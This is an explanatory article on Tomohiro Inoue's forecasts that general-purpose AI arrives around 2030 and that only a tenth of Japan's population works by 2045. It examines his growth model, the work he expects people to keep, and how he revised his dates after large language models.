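# Tomohiro Inoue's forecast of general-purpose AI by 2030 and mass unemployment by 2045

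## What did Inoue forecast, and why did he choose 2030?

Tomohiro Inoue is a macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects growth and employment. In 2015 and 2016 he forecast that AI able to do many kinds of task, as a person can, would appear around 2030, and that only one person in ten would be in paid work by around 2045. He took the 2030 date from a group of AI researchers who had a plan for building such a system, and came up with the employment figure himself.

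Inoue studied computer science, took a job at an IT company and then went to graduate school in economics, as he recounts in *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか* (2018), the slides of a talk on how AI will change the economy. He holds a doctorate in economics. In February 2015, he and Koichi Takahashi, an AI researcher at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, founded a study group to discuss AI's effects on society. Inoue joined Komazawa that April.

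The forecast depends on a distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI. Narrow AI is AI built for one purpose. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* (2016), a report of a talk that Inoue and Takahashi gave that August, offers Google's search engine and the voice recognition in Siri as examples. General-purpose AI, which most English-language writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is in the words of Inoue's 2018 slides AI that can apply its intelligence in all sorts of situations, as human beings do. He added that research on it had only just begun and that every AI then in existence was narrow. (His later definitions are more concrete and refer to work done on a computer.)

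The distinction matters to an economist because it affects whether people who lose their jobs can find other work. When a bank installs cash machines, its tellers can move to other occupations, which economists call labour mobility. Inoue argued in the 2016 talk that general-purpose AI, once built into a robot that could move like a person, might make almost every occupation unnecessary, which would leave displaced workers with nowhere to move. He therefore expected the serious trouble to start with the arrival of general-purpose AI, not with the boom in narrow AI that was already under way.

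### The article and the book

The employment claim goes back to an article Inoue wrote for the 6 October 2015 issue of *Weekly Economist*, a Japanese business magazine. Its title translates roughly as "Occupations AI will take: in 30 years a tenth of the population will be able to work". The Japanese verb means "can work", so the headline is about how many people the economy will have a use for, not how many would want a job. Inoue cited the article in 2018 and again in his 2026 slides on work in the society of 2050, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*.

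The subtitle of the book that followed in 2016, *Jinko Chino to Keizai no Mirai* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"), gives 2030 as the year of a great employment collapse. This seems to contradict the article, since thirty years from 2015 is 2045.

Chen (2018), a scholar of futures studies, reviewed the Chinese edition in *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》* and describes 2030 as the book's dividing line between an age of narrow AI and an age of general-purpose AI. Employment could begin to collapse when general-purpose AI and robots mature around that year. The collapse would peak about 2045, when machines have taken over most work and AI may surpass human intelligence. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also gave 2045 as the date of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours.

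Inoue has since used the same fifteen-year gap. In *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, Inoue (2021) discussed logistics, which a Japanese government council had planned to automate completely by 2030. He thought 2030 was more likely to be the year when all the necessary technologies would first exist. He allowed about fifteen years for them to spread, which puts nearly complete automation around 2045. He also recalled predicting that unemployment caused by AI would be common by around 2030. That is a stronger claim than saying it would only begin then, so part of his forecast can be tested in the years just after 2030.

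The one-in-ten figure is best read as a headline number that Inoue stood by and cited for years without stating how likely he thought it was. The headline gives no probability, and Chen reports the loss of work by 90% of people as a plain prediction. Neither presents it as a worst case. But Inoue left the figure out when he summarised the book himself in 2026. He listed general-purpose AI around 2030, the possibility of explosive growth, serious unemployment from AI, the danger of a deflationary slump if demand failed to keep up with supply, and the need for a basic income.

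### One in ten of whom?

The tenth of people forecast to be in work is a tenth of the whole population, including infants and pensioners, not a tenth of today's workers. Japan had about 127 million people in 2015, so a tenth is 12.7 million. In *人口減少下でのテクノロジー失業に関する諸問題*, a 2017 paper on technological unemployment in a shrinking population, Nakashio puts the number of people in work in March 2016 at 63.39 million, about half the population. The forecast therefore implies that the share of people in work will fall from about half to a tenth, leaving jobs for roughly one in five of those employed in 2016.

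Chen's wording, in which 90% of people lose their work, suggests something harsher. If nine in ten workers lost their jobs, about 6.3 million would remain employed, half as many as the title of the original article implies. That title gives the population (人口) as the base, which matters to anyone checking the forecast against employment statistics.

The headcount will also change because Japan's population is shrinking. Nakashio quotes an official projection that it will fall by 19.61 million, or 15.5%, by 2040. That would leave about 107 million people, and a tenth of that is 10.7 million. The same projection shows the working-age population falling faster, by 24.8%, so the share of Japanese in work would probably fall a little even without AI, though it would not fall to anywhere near a tenth.

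Nakashio reports estimates that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published in April 2016. The ministry expected 7.35 million fewer people in work by 2030 if the country failed to take up the new technologies, and 1.61 million fewer if it succeeded. Inoue's figure, applied to the 2015 population, implies a loss of about 50 million, nearly seven times the ministry's bad scenario, though he allowed twice as long for it. Unlike Inoue, the ministry's officials thought that more automation would save jobs on balance, because Japan would lose its markets to foreign competitors if it lagged behind.

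### A date borrowed from brain research

Inoue took the year 2030 from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that aims to build general-purpose AI, rather than from an economic model. He named this source in *The Second Great Divergence*, a paper for the 2016 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Takahashi, with whom he had founded the study group, was the Initiative's vice-chair. The date therefore came from people who knew the technical work closely and also had every reason to believe in it.

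The initiative's method assumes that the brain consists of parts with distinct functions. Researchers write a separate machine-learning program to imitate what each part does, such as one for the neocortex and one for the hippocampus, which handles memory. Then they join the programs. If the assumption is right, something like human cognition should emerge from the combination. Takahashi called the design for the combined system a cognitive architecture.

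Whole brain emulation would copy the brain much more literally, by recording its entire network and reproducing it as software. The Hitachi report puts that network at 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between them). Emulation would require capturing every connection, though not understanding what each part is for. Whole brain architecture needs only a working imitation of each part's function, which largely explains why Inoue thought it was so much nearer. In a timeline in his 2018 slides, the age of narrow AI lasts until 2030, when the age of whole brain architecture begins, and the age of whole brain emulation begins in 2120.

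His choice between the two methods also affected his employment forecast. An architecture is not a full copy of a brain, so he reasoned that it would lack some human feelings and senses. He therefore expected people to keep some creative, managerial and hospitality work even after general-purpose AI had spread.

Was the nearer method really within fifteen years' reach? Takahashi was candid at the August 2016 talk that nobody had fully proven the approach. He broke it down into three hypotheses that researchers still had to test:

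- The brain divides into modules. Takahashi thought the evidence supported this at a large scale, but at the level of fine structure the boundaries were hard to draw.
- Each module can be written as a machine-learning program with a well-defined function. This was not obvious. Researchers would have to spell out each region's operations, or find a single consistent principle behind them.
- Cognition emerges when the programs work together. What one program does, such as recognising objects, looks different in kind from what a whole brain does, and combining several learning programs raised problems that ordinary software engineering could not handle.

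All three would have to hold for the plan to succeed. The date was a research group's target that depended on three open scientific questions, so a prudent reader in 2016 would have put a wide margin of error around it.

Inoue's academic wording left room for that margin. In the conference paper, he wrote that the initiative expected its research and development to be "in sight" by 2030 (目処が立つ, meaning that one can see how a job will get done). He then argued that if general-purpose AI appears around 2030, a fourth industrial revolution will follow. The Hitachi reporter, covering the talk a few months later, wrote that people expected the whole brain architecture to be complete by about 2030, and elsewhere referred to the general-purpose AI that will be born in 2030. The reporter's wording may not be Inoue's. Still, the conference paper expected researchers to see how to finish the work by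 2030, while the published report expected the finished system by then, and the book's subtitle put a collapse in employment on the same date. The 2018 slides give "2030~?" as the start of the fourth industrial revolution.

Inoue's economic argument does not depend on the date. Inoue (2017) argued in *第二の大分岐*, a journal article on the same theme, that the employment rate approaches zero if general-purpose AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. If the initiative had said 2050, the same argument about jobs would have applied, starting twenty years later.

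In 2021, nine years before Inoue's date, the initiative was still working on specifications. It had drawn up a standard format, the brain reference architecture, which pairs a description of how information flows through the brain's anatomy with a diagram of the functions that each component might perform. Many of the engineers who write brain-inspired software have no deep knowledge of neuroscience, and a shared format lets specialists divide up the work. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) used this format and described its approach as one for building parts of modules, which is far short of assembling a whole brain. The subtitle of *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) refers to accelerating the development of general-purpose AI by referring to the brain, a more modest aim than completing it by a given year. Inoue has since moved to another route.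 His 2026 slides place general-purpose AI after further progress in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and he points out that today's AI is not a whole brain emulation.

### What he told the ministry in 2018

On 18 September 2018, Inoue gave his most careful account of the forecast in a lecture to officials at Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, for a study group on the year 2050. The ministry's *２０５０年研究会 ～未来デザインフォーラム～（第３回）講演要旨* (2018) summarises the lecture.

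By then he had a second argument for the date, based on language rather than the brain. AI could not yet understand language accurately, but he cited a prediction, without naming its author, that it would grasp the meaning of words around 2025. General-purpose AI might then appear, and with it perhaps robots that could do all of a household's chores or a care worker's entire job. This argument is looser than the initiative's roadmap because it includes no method for giving AI the missing ability. Its advantage is that it does not depend on any one method.

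He also expected changes around 2030 that did not depend on general-purpose AI. He thought fully self-driving trucks would take until about then, so manual workers would remain scarce through the 2020s while office staff became surplus. He called this a patchwork labour market. He also told the officials that no statistics yet showed AI raising Japan's overall productivity or growth. He expected the effect to become visible around 2030, or in 2025 at the earliest. These modest claims can be checked, and they give 2030 some significance even for readers who reject the idea of general-purpose AI.

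Inoue acknowledged in the lecture that many AI researchers doubted whether anyone could develop general-purpose AI. Nakashio, who had read the 2016 book, doubted the timing for three reasons. Much about the brain remained unexplained, above all how it processes information, so engineers had no specification to imitate. Robots would need far better artificial muscles and joints before they could grip, twist and lift as people do. And companies would not replace workers with a machine that cost more than the wages it saved. The first objection applies directly to the whole brain architecture, and the initiative's slow progress supports it, but it does not apply to a system that reaches general ability without copying the brain. The objections about robots and costs concern how quickly jobs would disappear after general-purpose AI arrives, however it is built.

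Inoue also conceded that technical progress had never pushed up unemployment over the long run, a point economists usually raise against forecasts like his. But he said this was no guarantee for the future, and that unemployment had stayed down only because people who lost their jobs had moved to other ones.

Inoue's 2018 account of the scale of job losses was more cautious than the 2015 headline. He told the officials that the possibility of AI and robots leaving a considerable number of people without work was "not that low", though people tend to consider this view extreme. He didn't give them a probability or estimate the fraction of the population that would be affected. He thought the Japanese were too reluctant to consider the worst, and urged the officials to always assume the worst scenario and think about how to reduce the risk.

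## How did he get from general-purpose AI to one person in ten at work by 2045?

Inoue's employment forecast starts from his claim that general-purpose AI would leave displaced workers with no other occupation to move to. He worked out the consequences using a growth model without labour, and allowed time for the technology to spread. His argument supports a forecast of very low employment, but not the specific figure of one in ten.

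### Why changing jobs might stop working

Machines have eliminated occupations before. Inoue noted in his 2018 slides that the power loom replaced handloom weavers, the car replaced coachmen, and computers and calculators replaced clerks who did sums by hand. A diagram in his 2026 slides shows workers moving from farming to industry and then to services. In each sector, machines raised productivity, demand eventually levelled off, and surplus workers left for the next one, but the diagram has only a question mark after services.

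Inoue (2025), in *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*, an essay on work in the AI era, argues that AI becomes more like a person as it advances, unlike earlier machines such as the steam engine. One person can play shogi, tell a cat from a dog, do office work and talk to customers, while a shogi program can only play shogi. Someone who loses one job therefore has other abilities to sell. Once AI has the same range, however, it could also fill the next job that the displaced worker was about to apply for. Software would be enough for office jobs, but manual jobs would also require general-purpose robots, which can do most physical tasks about as well as a person.

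Inoue thought changing jobs was a poor solution for displaced workers even before general-purpose AI. In the 2018 ministry lecture, he told officials that office workers displaced by computers were mostly moving into low-paid manual work, and few into professional jobs. He also pointed to the falling share of Americans in the labour force since 2000 as a possible sign that computers were permanently reducing employment. That is weak evidence, since an ageing population also lowers that share, and he acknowledged that Japan's share had recently risen.

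The "lump of labour" fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Inoue accepted in the lecture that this belief is mistaken, and his reply about changing jobs does not depend on it. An economy can create any amount of new work and still leave people idle if machines do that work too. For the same reason, he doubted that stimulating demand, the standard remedy for unemployment, would work. According to the Hitachi report of his 2016 talk, he thought that even if a government succeeded in stimulating demand, AI and robots might take the resulting jobs.

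His reply is less convincing if capable machines are scarce or expensive. Companies would then use them where they bring the largest gain and keep hiring people for other work, even if a machine could do every job better. Whether people keep their jobs would depend on what the machines can do, what they cost, and how low a wage people would accept.

### When cheaper goods save jobs

The 2026 slides add that automation causes no unemployment if lower prices raise demand enough. When a company needs fewer workers to make a product, the price can fall and customers may buy more. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. Inoue expects it to be high for luxuries and low for necessities, which people buy in much the same quantity whatever they cost.

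In an example that is not Inoue's, a new machine lets half the workers in a chair factory make as many chairs as before, and the price of a chair falls by half. The factory still needs all its old workers if customers buy twice as many chairs, but only 60% of them if customers buy just 20% more.

Inoue used this point against people who say that AI will raise productivity without causing unemployment. To him the two go together, because higher productivity means fewer workers for a given output. He also saw little difference between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. A program that helps an office worker prepare slides would replace a colleague whose whole job was preparing slides. Similarly, he said in his 2018 slides that online shopping creates work for the engineers who maintain the site but takes it from shop assistants.

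The elasticity test applies to one product at a time. Customers who save money on chairs can spend it on something else, which also has to be made. So the argument depends on whether people or machines do that work.

### The work left for people

Inoue expected creative, managerial and hospitality work, which he abbreviates as CMH, to survive. Creativity covers writing novels, making films, doing research and planning new products. Management means running companies, shops and factories. Hospitality includes care work, nursing, hotel work and massage.

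He gave his reasons in an interview, Nation Thailand's *AI will take over many jobs but there is room for humans* (2017). AI can judge whether a product will sell if similar products have sold before, but an unprecedented product has no sales history. Managers must make final decisions and deal with the unexpected. In hospitality, people's empathy makes them better at calming others and keeping a conversation lively.

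His 2025 essay develops the first reason with a thought experiment in which someone paints the first Impressionist picture. An AI trained on every earlier painting would struggle to recognize its appeal, because the data contain no record of anyone liking one. A person can look at it and notice their own reaction. This is a fair explanation of why AI might need people, but it does not show that AI would need many of them or that they would be paid. A company could get the same information by showing the picture to a few hundred volunteers.

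Inoue did not think CMH workers would be safe from competition either. His example in the 2016 talk was the bartender, who has to entertain customers as well as pour drinks. He doubted that AI could be hospitable quite as a person is, but thought it could keep learning by imitation and might overtake many people. Some bartenders would lose their jobs to machines, while others would keep attracting customers.

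Care work is harder to classify. Inoue lists it under hospitality, among the jobs that remain, but the robots he described to the ministry might take over all of it. Because Japan is ageing so fast, whether they do greatly affects how many people stay in work.

Pay is a further problem. He told the officials that moving as many people as possible into CMH work would greatly reduce technological unemployment but could be a disaster for incomes. In most occupations, a large group earns a middling income. In creative ones, a few people do very well and the largest group earns almost nothing. In his 2021 essay, Inoue put that group's earnings at 100,000 yen a year or less and asked whether jobs that pay so little count as employment. He said an unemployed person would be angry to be told to become a YouTuber. If such people don't count as employed, the number in work could fall to a tenth of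 the population even though many more were earning something.

### A growth model without labour

The mathematical part of Inoue's case concerns economic growth. He starts from the standard model of an industrial economy, in which output depends on both machines and workers:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L labour. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. In his example, two machines and five workers make three cars, so four machines and ten workers make six. If the owner buys more machines without hiring anyone, each new machine adds less output than the one before.

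This limits growth. Once the economy has built up its capital, it reaches a steady state in which output grows about as fast as technology improves. Inoue told the ministry that the model gives growth of at most about 2% a year, close to the United States' rate over the previous twenty years. On this view, China and India grew faster because they were still catching up.

He then removed labour. In what he calls the pure mechanised economy, machines, including AI and robots, produce goods by themselves. Inoue's 2016 conference paper used the French economist Thomas Piketty's name for it, the "pure robot economy". Three equations, which his 2026 slides repeat, describe it:

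- Output is Y = AK, which gives the AK model its name.
- Capital grows each year by sY − δK, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ the share of capital that wears out.
- Technology, A, improves at a constant rate g.

Since Y divided by K equals A, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Output grows at that rate plus g. If technology starts at A₀, the growth rate after t years is therefore:

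sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

The first term rises every year, so growth speeds up even though technology improves at a steady pace. Machines can make more machines, and because a shortage of workers no longer limits production, the extra machines don't become less useful.

The following figures are illustrative and are not Inoue's. They assume that people invest a fifth of output (s = 0.2), that 5% of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.05), that technology improves by 2% a year (g = 0.02) and that A₀ is 0.3.

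| Years from the start | Growth rate without labour | Output without labour (start = 1) | Output at a steady 2% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 5.1% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 7.9% | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The result is sensitive to the starting point. With A₀ at 0.15, growth begins at zero and reaches only about 2.5% after 30 years. Growth accelerates in the model, but no one can tell from it whether the acceleration would be noticeable by 2045 without first measuring how productive the machines are.

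Inoue expected countries that adopted general-purpose AI early to pull far ahead of the others. He called this the "second great divergence", after the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's term for the gap that opened between the West and much of the world during the Industrial Revolution.

Inoue's later paper, *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (2025), added another source of acceleration, the automation of scientific research. This would make technology improve faster, whereas the original model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate.

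### What the model leaves out

The model's most important conclusion about work is one of its assumptions. Inoue left labour out of Y = AK because he assumed that AI can replace it completely. The 2016 paper supposes that AI replaces most human labour, but then describes an economy that needs none. If production still requires some human work, and that work combines with machines as in the standard model, then each extra machine again adds less output than the last. Growth might settle at a high rate, but it would not accelerate for ever.

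Inoue told the ministry that people in this economy would still do research, manage production and plan products, while machines made the goods. The equations leave these people out, although somebody or something has to do the research that makes A grow. The equations also describe only how much the economy could produce, and Inoue himself raised the danger that there might not be buyers for it.

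The biggest problem for the forecast is that employment in the model heads towards zero rather than a tenth. Inoue's 2015 paper, an early version from the same year as the magazine article, already contained this result. In his 2017 journal article, wages' share of national income also approaches zero and the share going to owners of capital approaches 100%. He proposes a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of earnings, and uses 70,000 yen a month as an example. It would support people who own no capital and can no longer earn a wage.

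### Fifteen years for the technology to spread

The equations contain no calendar date either. Inoue's fullest explanation of 2045 is the fifteen-year adoption lag in his 2021 essay, where he uses logistics to show why manual work would be slow to automate. Robots could already carry goods around a warehouse, but people still took most products off the shelves because robot arms were too clumsy. Self-driving trucks were still experimental. Engineers had to develop both the AI and the machine it would control, and make them work together. Even after 2045, he expected people to watch the process on monitors and deal with surprises, which is why he wrote of "nearly" complete automation.

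This is weak support for the employment forecast. Inoue introduced the fifteen years with an "if" and cited no evidence for the number. The essay also covers only one industry, and the machines it describes don't need general intelligence. It makes 2045 a reasonable guess for warehouses and trucks, but gives little reason to expect nine-tenths of the population to be out of work by then.

The 2025 essay suggests that assuming a single delay between the arrival of general-purpose AI and the loss of jobs is too simple. General-purpose AI is software, so it would be cheap to buy and people worldwide could use it almost immediately, though companies would need years to reorganise their work around it. Robots cost money to buy, install, power, maintain and update, and Inoue expected small companies and developing countries to be especially slow to adopt them. Office jobs could therefore disappear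 well before 2045, while many manual jobs might last beyond it, but employment would fall to one person in ten only if both kinds of job disappeared.

### Where does the tenth come from?

Inoue's slides from 2018 and 2026 cite the magazine article but don't include a calculation of the one-in-ten figure. Chen's review of the book doesn't include one either, so readers can't check from these sources how he reached it.

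The one-in-ten figure is probably Inoue's estimate of how many people CMH work would support, since he expected little other work to remain. At Japan's 2015 population, CMH work would have to employ about 12.7 million people. Whether this is too many or too few depends on questions he was undecided about, such as how far robots can take over care.

The slides do show that the article drew on a well-known 2013 study of automation by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with at least a 70% chance of automation within ten to twenty years. Iwamoto (2020) explains in *AIが日本の雇用に与える影響の将来予測と政策提言* that they assessed 702 occupations for three things that are difficult for machines: creativity, social intelligence, and perceiving and handling objects. The first two overlap with Inoue's creativity and hospitality.

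The 47% estimate alone would not reduce the share of people working to a tenth. Even if 47% of Japan's 63.39 million workers in 2016 had lost their jobs and found no others, nearly 34 million people, more than a quarter of the population, would still have been working. Inoue's figure of a tenth depends on the further job losses he expected from general-purpose AI.

In the 2016 talk he also cautioned that Frey and Osborne's 47% reflected only whether machines could technically do a job. Companies would keep their workers if machines cost more, so nobody could yet tell whether the occupations on the list would disappear. He added that much would depend on how far real wages fell. That caveat also applies to his own forecast, because falling wages could leave many people in work but poorly paid.

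Koichi Iwamoto, a researcher at Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, was much harsher about the study, writing in *人工知能（AI）等と「雇用の未来」「人材育成・働き方」* (2019) that hardly any specialist still took the 47% seriously. Frey and Osborne had assumed that a machine would take over either all of an occupation or none of it. But a shop assistant greets customers, explains products, takes money and gives change, and a machine may do only some of these tasks. When the German research institute ZEW redid the estimate task by task, the American figure fell to 9%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put Japan's at 7%.

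Isamu Yamamoto (2019), an economist at Keio University, raised the same objection in *ＡＩと雇用（下）*, an article in the *Nikkei* newspaper. He added that the Oxford estimates rested on machine-learning experts' subjective judgements about which jobs a computer could do, so statistical refinement could not make them very accurate.

The lower estimates do not forecast total employment either. Osborne told Iwamoto in 2016 that the study had ignored new jobs, and ZEW's recalculation also ignored them. Iwamoto therefore gave more weight to a German government institute's projection for 2035, in which Germany would lose 1.46 million jobs and gain 1.40 million. He thought the greater danger was inequality, as people lost skilled routine work and crowded into badly paid jobs.

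These criticisms are strong against reading the 47% as a prediction of unemployment. They weaken Inoue's main argument less, since it concerns a machine that can do all of a worker's tasks and then take the new jobs too. Iwamoto declined to look that far ahead. He wrote in 2020 that responsible researchers look about twenty years into the future, and he classed talk of the singularity as science fiction. Yet he wrote in the same paper that robots able to replace a low-skilled worker completely are certain to appear at some point. He thought employment in such work would then start to fall, unless people were still cheaper than the robots.

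## Did large language models change his dates?

Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, led Inoue to move his date for general-purpose AI a few years earlier, but in April 2026 he went back to "around 2030". He changed the rest of the forecast more than the date. He now expects general-purpose AI to develop from language models and agents rather than from an imitation of the brain, and his definition covers only work done on a computer.

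A few months after his book *AI Shitsugyo* ("AI Unemployment") came out, Inoue gave an interview for the February–March 2024 issue of *Works*, the magazine of Japan's Recruit Works Institute. He said he used to expect general-purpose AI around 2030, but ChatGPT and similar programs had probably brought it forward to between 2025 and 2030. He had asked one of them for a text on the history of AI and was shocked that it wrote much better than he did. Even so, he saw these programs as general-purpose AI in its infancy.

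In his 2025 essay, a chart gives "2027?" for general-purpose AI, while the text outlines a scenario in which it appears by 2030. He warned readers not to accept predictions of 2027 uncritically, but thought nobody could rule that year out any longer. On 15 April 2026 he presented his slides on work in 2050 to a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and a similar chart gave "around 2030?". According to the minutes, he described such AI as a few years away. He gave no reason for dropping 2027, which was then less than nine months away.

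| Year | Source | Date for general-purpose AI | Definition | Date for robots | Claim about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Works* interview | 2025–2030 | Does about half the tasks in people's jobs | No date | A talented few direct AI; most people do support work for AI or on-site work |
| 2025 | Essay | "2027?" in the chart, by 2030 in the text | Does most computer tasks at least as well as an average expert | 2030s | Office work shrinks first; direction work grows explosively |
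| 2025 | Paper on AGI (abstract) | No date | No definition | No date | Potentially mass unemployment |
| 2026 | Slides | "Around 2030?" | Does most of what an average worker can do on a computer | "2030s?" | Only a small minority in CMH work in 2050 |

### A narrower definition

In his 2018 slides, general-purpose AI meant AI that could apply its intelligence in all sorts of situations, as people do. By 2024 he was content with what he understood to be OpenAI's definition, AI that can do about half the tasks in people's jobs. (In 2026 he described OpenAI's definition differently, as AI that can produce about half the economic value people create. Half the tasks could be worth much more or much less than half the value.)

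In the 2025 essay, Inoue uses his own definition of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do most tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average expert in each. He leaves physical tasks, such as painting a wall or watering a plant, to general-purpose robots. He separates the breadth of an intelligence, meaning how many tasks it can do, from its height, meaning how well it does them. Some researchers would reserve the name for AI that can make a Nobel-winning discovery, which is a test of height. Inoue cares more about breadth, and chose the average expert as the minimum quality because a company could then use the AI in place of a person. In his example, ChatGPT already answered questions from across economics more accurately than the average economist, but it could not yet carry out economic research as a scholar does.

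His 2026 definition is easier to meet. The AI has to match ordinary workers instead of specialists, so tasks the average worker cannot do, such as drafting a merger contract or designing a circuit, no longer count. An easier target should have an earlier date, yet his moved from 2027 back to 2030. Either he had become much more cautious in a year or, more likely, he was simplifying for an audience of officials and did not mean the change in wording to be very significant.

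Inoue has kept his 2030 date but changed what it refers to, so for most purposes it is no longer the same forecast. His original case for mass unemployment required a machine that could do any job displaced workers might move into, including care and construction, and software on a computer can't do that. Only general-purpose AI and general-purpose robots together would create the conditions he described in 2016. According to Chen's review of the book, both would mature around 2030. Inoue now expects the robots sometime in the 2030s, which delays the combination his employment claim depends on by up to nine years.

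Adding the fifteen years Inoue once allowed for automation to spread through logistics gives a date between 2045 and 2054 for manual work, though he has not published this calculation. It suggests that 2045, once his date for the peak of the employment collapse, is now the earliest date consistent with his assumptions.

The new definition is at least easier to test. Anyone can list computer tasks and check how many an AI does as well as a person, whereas "all sorts of situations" doesn't specify when to stop testing.

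### Agents, and other people's forecasts

Inoue used to rely on one organisation's plan for building a whole brain architecture, but now relies on a trend in products. In the essay he notes that a single language model can already write, translate, program, recognise images and hold a spoken conversation, which makes it far more general than earlier AI. Later agents, such as OpenAI's Operator and the Chinese start-up Monica's Manus, can also take actions for a user, such as booking a restaurant or building a web application and putting it online. Inoue expects companies to hand most office work to such agents, with a core agent coordinating others for sales and customer service, and he treats general-purpose AI as the next stage.

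This is better evidence than the brain plan in one respect, because people can buy and test the products. But a trend in what products can do does not supply a date. For that, he turns to other forecasters:

- Ray Kurzweil expects general-purpose AI in 2029.
- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected AI to surpass the most intelligent human by 2026 at the latest.
- Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, put general-purpose AI five to twenty years away.
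- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and his co-authors chose the same year for their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

Inoue emphasized that these predictions were moving earlier and, in his view, converging on 2027. The evidence for convergence looks weak. His two examples of a 2027 forecast come from former employees of the same company, who may well have shared information and assumptions. Hinton's range runs from 2029 to 2044, and Kurzweil settled on 2029 long before large language models existed, so his date can't be a response to them.

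The forecasters also use different tests. Musk was talking about AI surpassing the smartest person alive, which is a matter of height in Inoue's terms, while Inoue's own test is mostly about breadth. Together, the forecasts make 2030 a reasonable guess, but they support the years on either side about as well.

### Office work before manual work

In 2018, Inoue already expected a surplus of office staff and a shortage of manual workers during the 2020s. Because of general-purpose AI, he now forecasts a "white-collar crisis" instead of just a surplus, well before any comparable crisis for manual workers. The 2026 slides list creative workers as the first to be affected, then office workers in general, then scientists, and manual workers last.

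His main reason is that companies can adopt software much more cheaply than robots. The other obstacle is robots' limited dexterity. The essay mentions that robots have difficulty picking up a tomato or unfolding a shirt, and in 2026 he explained in more detail why a robot hairdresser would be hard to build. Every head is different, the robot has to cut to the millimetre, and it can't put hair back. Nobody can define a good haircut precisely, and a mistake could injure the customer.

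The slides slightly weaken the argument from cost. They list Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, at $20,000 to $30,000, with sales to companies and households starting in 2026. That price is roughly a year's pay for many Japanese workers, before installation and upkeep. If robots at that price could reliably do a full day's work, the purchase cost would not delay employers for long, so his timetable for manual jobs depends mostly on dexterity and reliability.

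Until then, he thinks office workers should move into manual jobs. He reported in 2025 that Japan had about 0.32 vacancies for each person seeking general clerical work and about five for each person seeking construction work. He considers this move desirable as well as necessary. Some of his students would much rather work in a restaurant than at a desk, but feel that graduates are supposed to have office jobs. In the *Works* interview, he called on the government to substantially raise pay for care workers and nursery staff, whose wages it regulates.

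This may be good advice for the next decade, but by his own dates it is not a lasting solution. Someone who leaves an office job for construction work at 35 in 2030 could face competition from general-purpose robots before turning 45. By April 2026, according to the minutes, Inoue was telling officials that the robots would cause unemployment among manual workers too.

### Direction work and ghost work

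Inoue expects most of the office work that survives to be either direction work or ghost work. Direction work is deciding what AI should make and instructing it, as a film director instructs a crew. Ghost work is the behind-the-scenes human labour that keeps AI running, such as labelling violent images so a program can learn to filter them out.

He argues that people will still have direction work, for the same reason that AI would struggle to see the appeal of the first Impressionist picture. The essay also gives the example of a back-scratcher. An AI has no back to itch, so it can't discover the problem unless people describe it, or test for itself whether a prototype brings relief. In 2026 he added that people have to keep making the important decisions as long as advanced AI might run out of control, so he thinks it is contradictory to fear both that AI will destroy humanity and that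 it will take every job. That is a reason to keep people in charge, but a company might need only a few of them, and competition could push it to manage with even fewer.

In the 2025 essay, Inoue expects direction work to grow explosively, and thinks most office workers will end up developing products or business models with AI. An app that took a skilled engineer three months might take someone with no programming experience less than three days. A major animated film that needed a director and 50 illustrators for a year might need only the director for a little over a month.

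These examples suggest there will be fewer paid jobs unless demand rises enormously. The film takes 612 person-months of work by the old method and slightly more than one by the new, so studios would have to make roughly 500 times as many films to employ the same number of people, but audiences have limited time to watch them. Companies would have to make at least 30 times as many apps to keep the same number of people employed.

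Earning money would be difficult even if output did explode. Copying a film or an app already costs almost nothing, and the 2026 slides suggest that AI will bring the initial cost of making one close to zero too. That initial cost used to keep most competitors out. Without it, a vast number of people can offer something similar, and few of them can charge much.

Inoue's statements before and after the essay are closer to this conclusion. In 2024 he said that only people with a flair for directing would succeed as directors and that most people would do ghost work or on-site work. In 2026 he asked whether more than a handful could make a living from directing. Replying to a member of the study group, he predicted that a few "super workers" would earn nearly everything, that income from ghost work would be unstable, and that many people would get almost no work. He also asked on a slide whether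 the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear between 2026 and 2028.

The claims are consistent if very many people do direction work but very few earn a living from it. They are also consistent if the essay describes the years just after general-purpose AI arrives and the 2026 slides describe a later period, when robots have taken over manual work. But the essay says that most office workers will do direction work, without warning that it may not pay. The 2026 account is more convincing on whether it will pay, because it addresses who would buy all the new products.

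Another member of the study group, Oyama, asked how people who had never made anything could direct an AI well, since they might think they were in charge while the AI led them. Inoue agreed that good direction takes skill and knowledge, even though he expects employers to stop paying for either. He suggested messy practical experience and changes in education. This doesn't settle who would spend years learning skills with no market value of their own, which is another reason to expect that few people will direct AI successfully.

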